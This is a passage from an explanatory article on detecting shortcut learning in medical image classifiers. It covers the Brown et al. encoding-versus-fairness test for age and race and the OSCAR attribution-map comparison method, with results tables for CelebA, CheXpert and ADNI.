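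Their main example is a network that detects effusion, or fluid around the lungs. They gave it a second output that predicts the patient's age. During training, errors in the age prediction also adjust the part of the network that both outputs share, and they multiplied this adjustment by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the network encode age more strongly, while a negative one makes it discard information about age. They trained five networks for each of 25 factors, 125 in total.

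They then froze each network and trained a linear model to predict age from its features. A network trained only to predict age had an average error of 6.4 years at best. Guessing the average age for everyone gave an error of 13.6 years.

To measure unfairness, the team fitted two logistic curves to the network's yes-or-no answers, one for patients with effusion and one for patients without it. Each curve shows how the chance of a "yes" changes with age. If the slopes are $b_1$ and $b_0$, the measure, which they call separation, is

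$$s = \frac{|b_1| + |b_0|}{2}$$

and the error rates change by a factor of about $e^{s\,\Delta a}$ over $\Delta a$ years. For $s = 0.02$ and ten years, this is $e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$, or 22 percent per decade.

They then calculated the rank correlation between the error in predicting age and the separation. A negative correlation indicates a shortcut, since networks with less information about age were fairer. They repeated the experiment after dropping some patients from the training data to widen or close the age gap between those with and without effusion.

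| Training data | Age gap | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | about 0 | 0.116 | 0.218 |
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | −0.668 | below 0.001 |

The correlation grew with the age gap, as it should if the test detects shortcuts. The experiment also shows that how well a network encodes age is, on its own, weak evidence of whether it uses age as a shortcut. Among networks that predicted age with an error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance changed by an average of 1.6 percent per decade of age in those trained on balanced data and 47 percent in those trained on biased data.

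Brown and colleagues applied the same test to race in networks that detect an enlarged heart. Networks that encoded race more strongly were less fair, with a rank correlation of 0.469 between encoding and unfairness. Some networks were fairer than the original and just as accurate. This is good evidence that a network's diagnosis can rely on race, at least for that task and dataset.

A network that recognizes acne gave a different result. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, the network encoded age strongly, and it performed very unequally across ages. Yet changing the encoding had no significant effect on fairness, so the team suggests other causes, such as acne looking different in older patients. However, the correlation was −0.177 (p = 0.075), close to the −0.224 that they count as a shortcut in the original effusion data, so the two results differ less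 than they seem to.

The test works for diffuse cues because it doesn't require locating them. But it requires each patient's age or race, and the network must be retrained many times, so the test evaluates a way of training rather than one finished model. Brown and colleagues say that it detects whether a shortcut is present, not how strong it is.

### Comparing three sets of maps

The test by Brown and colleagues doesn't involve attribution maps. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues make the best case that maps can add something even when nobody can see the cue. Their method, OSCAR, checks whether a diagnostic model distributes its attribution over the image in the same way as a model trained to predict the suspected attribute, so nobody has to recognize what a map highlights.

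Suppose an auditor suspects that a model for effusion relies on the patient's sex. The method needs three models:

1. The audited model, trained on whatever data its developers used.
2. A balanced model, which learns the same diagnosis from data in which sex doesn't predict effusion.
3. A sex model, which learns to predict sex from the balanced data.

The auditor computes an attribution map from each model for every test image, using Grad-CAM in the main experiments. The auditor then divides each map into the same blocks and ranks them by average attribution, with rank 1 for the highest. The blocks' median ranks over all the images form one profile per model: $R^{\text{audited}}$, $R^{\text{balanced}}$ and $R^{\text{sex}}$.

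The simplest comparison is the pairwise correlation between the audited model's profile and the sex model's. It can be high for an innocent reason, because any two models may favour the middle of a chest X-ray over the black corners. OSCAR therefore also calculates a partial correlation, which first removes whatever the balanced model's profile can predict. If $r_{AS}$, $r_{AB}$ and $r_{SB}$ are the pairwise correlations between the audited ($A$), sex ($S$) and balanced ($B$) profiles, then

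$$\rho_{AS \cdot B} = \frac{r_{AS} - r_{AB}\,r_{SB}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{AB}^2)(1 - r_{SB}^2)}}$$

If $r_{AB}$ and $r_{SB}$ are both 0.8 and $r_{AS}$ is 0.64, the partial correlation is 0, so the similarity to the sex model is no greater than expected from the balanced model. If $r_{AS}$ is 0.9, the partial correlation is about 0.72, and the auditor has reason for concern.

The partial correlation is also a sum of contributions from the blocks. If $z_{A,r}$ and $z_{S,r}$ are the standardized remainders for block $r$ after removing the balanced model's influence, and there are $n$ blocks, then

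$$\rho_{AS \cdot B} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{r=1}^{n} z_{A,r}\,z_{S,r}$$

Plotting each product at its block gives a map of where the audited model resembles the sex model.

### Faces, chests and brains

The team tested OSCAR on three tasks: recognizing blond hair in CelebA's photographs of celebrities, effusion in CheXpert X-rays, and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans from ADNI, a large research project. In each case they made sex an almost perfect shortcut. The audited CelebA models were trained on 4,975 blond women and 4,975 men with other hair, but only 25 blond men and 25 women with other hair. The brain model's training data included only two women with Alzheimer's disease and four healthy men.

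| Dataset and network | Partial correlation |
|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 0.96–0.97 |
| CelebA, InceptionV3 | 0.85–0.86 |
| CheXpert, ResNet-50 | 0.90–0.92 |
| CheXpert, InceptionV3 | 0.76–0.80 |
| ADNI, ResNet-50 | 0.89 |

The ranges cover different ways of dividing the images. For brain images, the team used an anatomical atlas with 95 regions. The pairwise and partial correlations changed little when the team retrained the models from other random starting points. This is reassuring because individual attribution maps can vary a lot between training runs.

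OSCAR's high correlations under such extreme conditions would mean little if sound models also produced them. The team therefore added more of the rare combinations, such as blond men, until these made up 40 percent of the training data. The lowest group accuracy rose, and the partial correlation fell. The pairwise correlation changed less, and hardly at all on CheXpert.

The same experiment confirmed that a model can encode sex without relying on it heavily. A simple classifier predicted sex from the features of the most biased CelebA ResNet-50 with an AUROC of 0.982, and from those of the balanced model with an AUROC of 0.972. For CheXpert, the AUROCs were 0.924 and 0.909. The balanced models encoded sex almost as strongly as the biased ones, but their worst-group accuracy was far higher.

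The p-values deserve less weight than the correlations. The team calculated them by shuffling the blocks 10,000 times, which treats the blocks as independent, but Grad-CAM maps are so coarse that neighbouring blocks largely repeat each other.

### Telling a localized cue from a diffuse one

As the training data became more balanced, the partial correlation on CelebA fell below zero, while on CheXpert it mostly declined towards zero. The team interprets the negative values as a sign that the cue is localized. The signs of a person's sex are concentrated in parts of the face, so a model that stops using them ranks those blocks lower than the balanced model does. If the cue is spread over the whole chest, there is no particular set of blocks to avoid, so the correlation only declines towards zero.

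The contribution maps are consistent with this. On CelebA, they highlighted the lower face for the biased models and shifted towards the hair as the data became more balanced. On CheXpert, the contributions were scattered, perhaps partly because breast tissue casts a shadow over much of the image.

This is reasonable evidence but not proof, as the paper acknowledges. Fluid around the lungs doesn't always appear in the same place, which might be why the maps look scattered. The InceptionV3 maps for CheXpert also showed possible signs of a localized cue near one corner, and the partial correlation became slightly negative at the end. An auditor with a single finished model could compute the map but not the trend, which requires a series of models trained on increasingly balanced data.

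### Weakening the suspicious regions

To test whether the highlighted regions matter, the team changed how much each region counted towards the answer. They made one map of where the audited model resembles the sex model and another of where it resembles the balanced model, then subtracted the second from the first. Just before the network averages its last feature maps over the image, they multiplied the features by one factor in regions where the difference map was positive and by another where it was negative. They chose the factors on three quarters of the test images and measured accuracy on the remaining quarter. As a control, they moved the values in the difference map to the wrong places.

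These are the accuracies for the worst-served group, in percent:

| Dataset and network | Before | After | With misplaced values |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 20.8 | 74.8 | 21.1 |
| CelebA, InceptionV3 | 17.2 | 38.0 | 27.1 |
| CheXpert, ResNet-50 | 25.9 | 30.3 | 21.2 |
| CheXpert, InceptionV3 | 34.6 | 33.4 | 26.1 |

The first result is impressive, and the control shows that it depended on where the weights were placed. Unlike the correlations, it comes from intervening on the model, though the regions may contain legitimate evidence as well as the shortcut. On chest X-rays, the gain was small for one network and absent for the other. This would be expected if the cue and the disease occupy the same regions, because weakening a region would then weaken both. The team didn't try the procedure on brain scans, which would have required fitting the map to each person's brain.

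Editing the network's internal features can miss such a cue too. When the team removed the single direction in the features that best predicted sex, the predictions hardly changed, even though the biased models' poor accuracy on the rare combinations shows that they used sex. The information was presumably spread over many directions.

### What an auditor must already suspect

A person cannot recognize "sex" by looking at a heatmap of a chest. OSCAR removes this obstacle by using a comparison with a model that predicts sex.

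Its output still describes only locations, so two models may rank the blocks in the same order but use different properties of them, like the classifiers that used the size and the brightness of a fox's ears. The images must also be roughly aligned, so that a block covers the same part of the body in each. If a cue gave every block the same attribution, there would be no order to compare. A cue in the histogram of an X-ray could come close to that, although real maps are rarely so even.

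The method also needs sex labels for the images and a balanced training set. An auditor with those labels can measure accuracy for each group, which already revealed a severe problem in these experiments. OSCAR adds evidence about whether a shortcut is the cause and where it lies. This makes it useful for confirming shortcuts based on cues that nobody can see, but someone has to suspect that sex plays a role before training a model to predict it.

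An auditor could use the method to search more broadly by training one model for each attribute in the hospital's records, such as age, scanner, ward and direction of view, and comparing each with the audited model. The auditor would have little need to suspect a particular attribute beforehand, but would have to correct for the number of comparisons and confirm any match with an intervention test. The search could not find a cue that the hospital never recorded.
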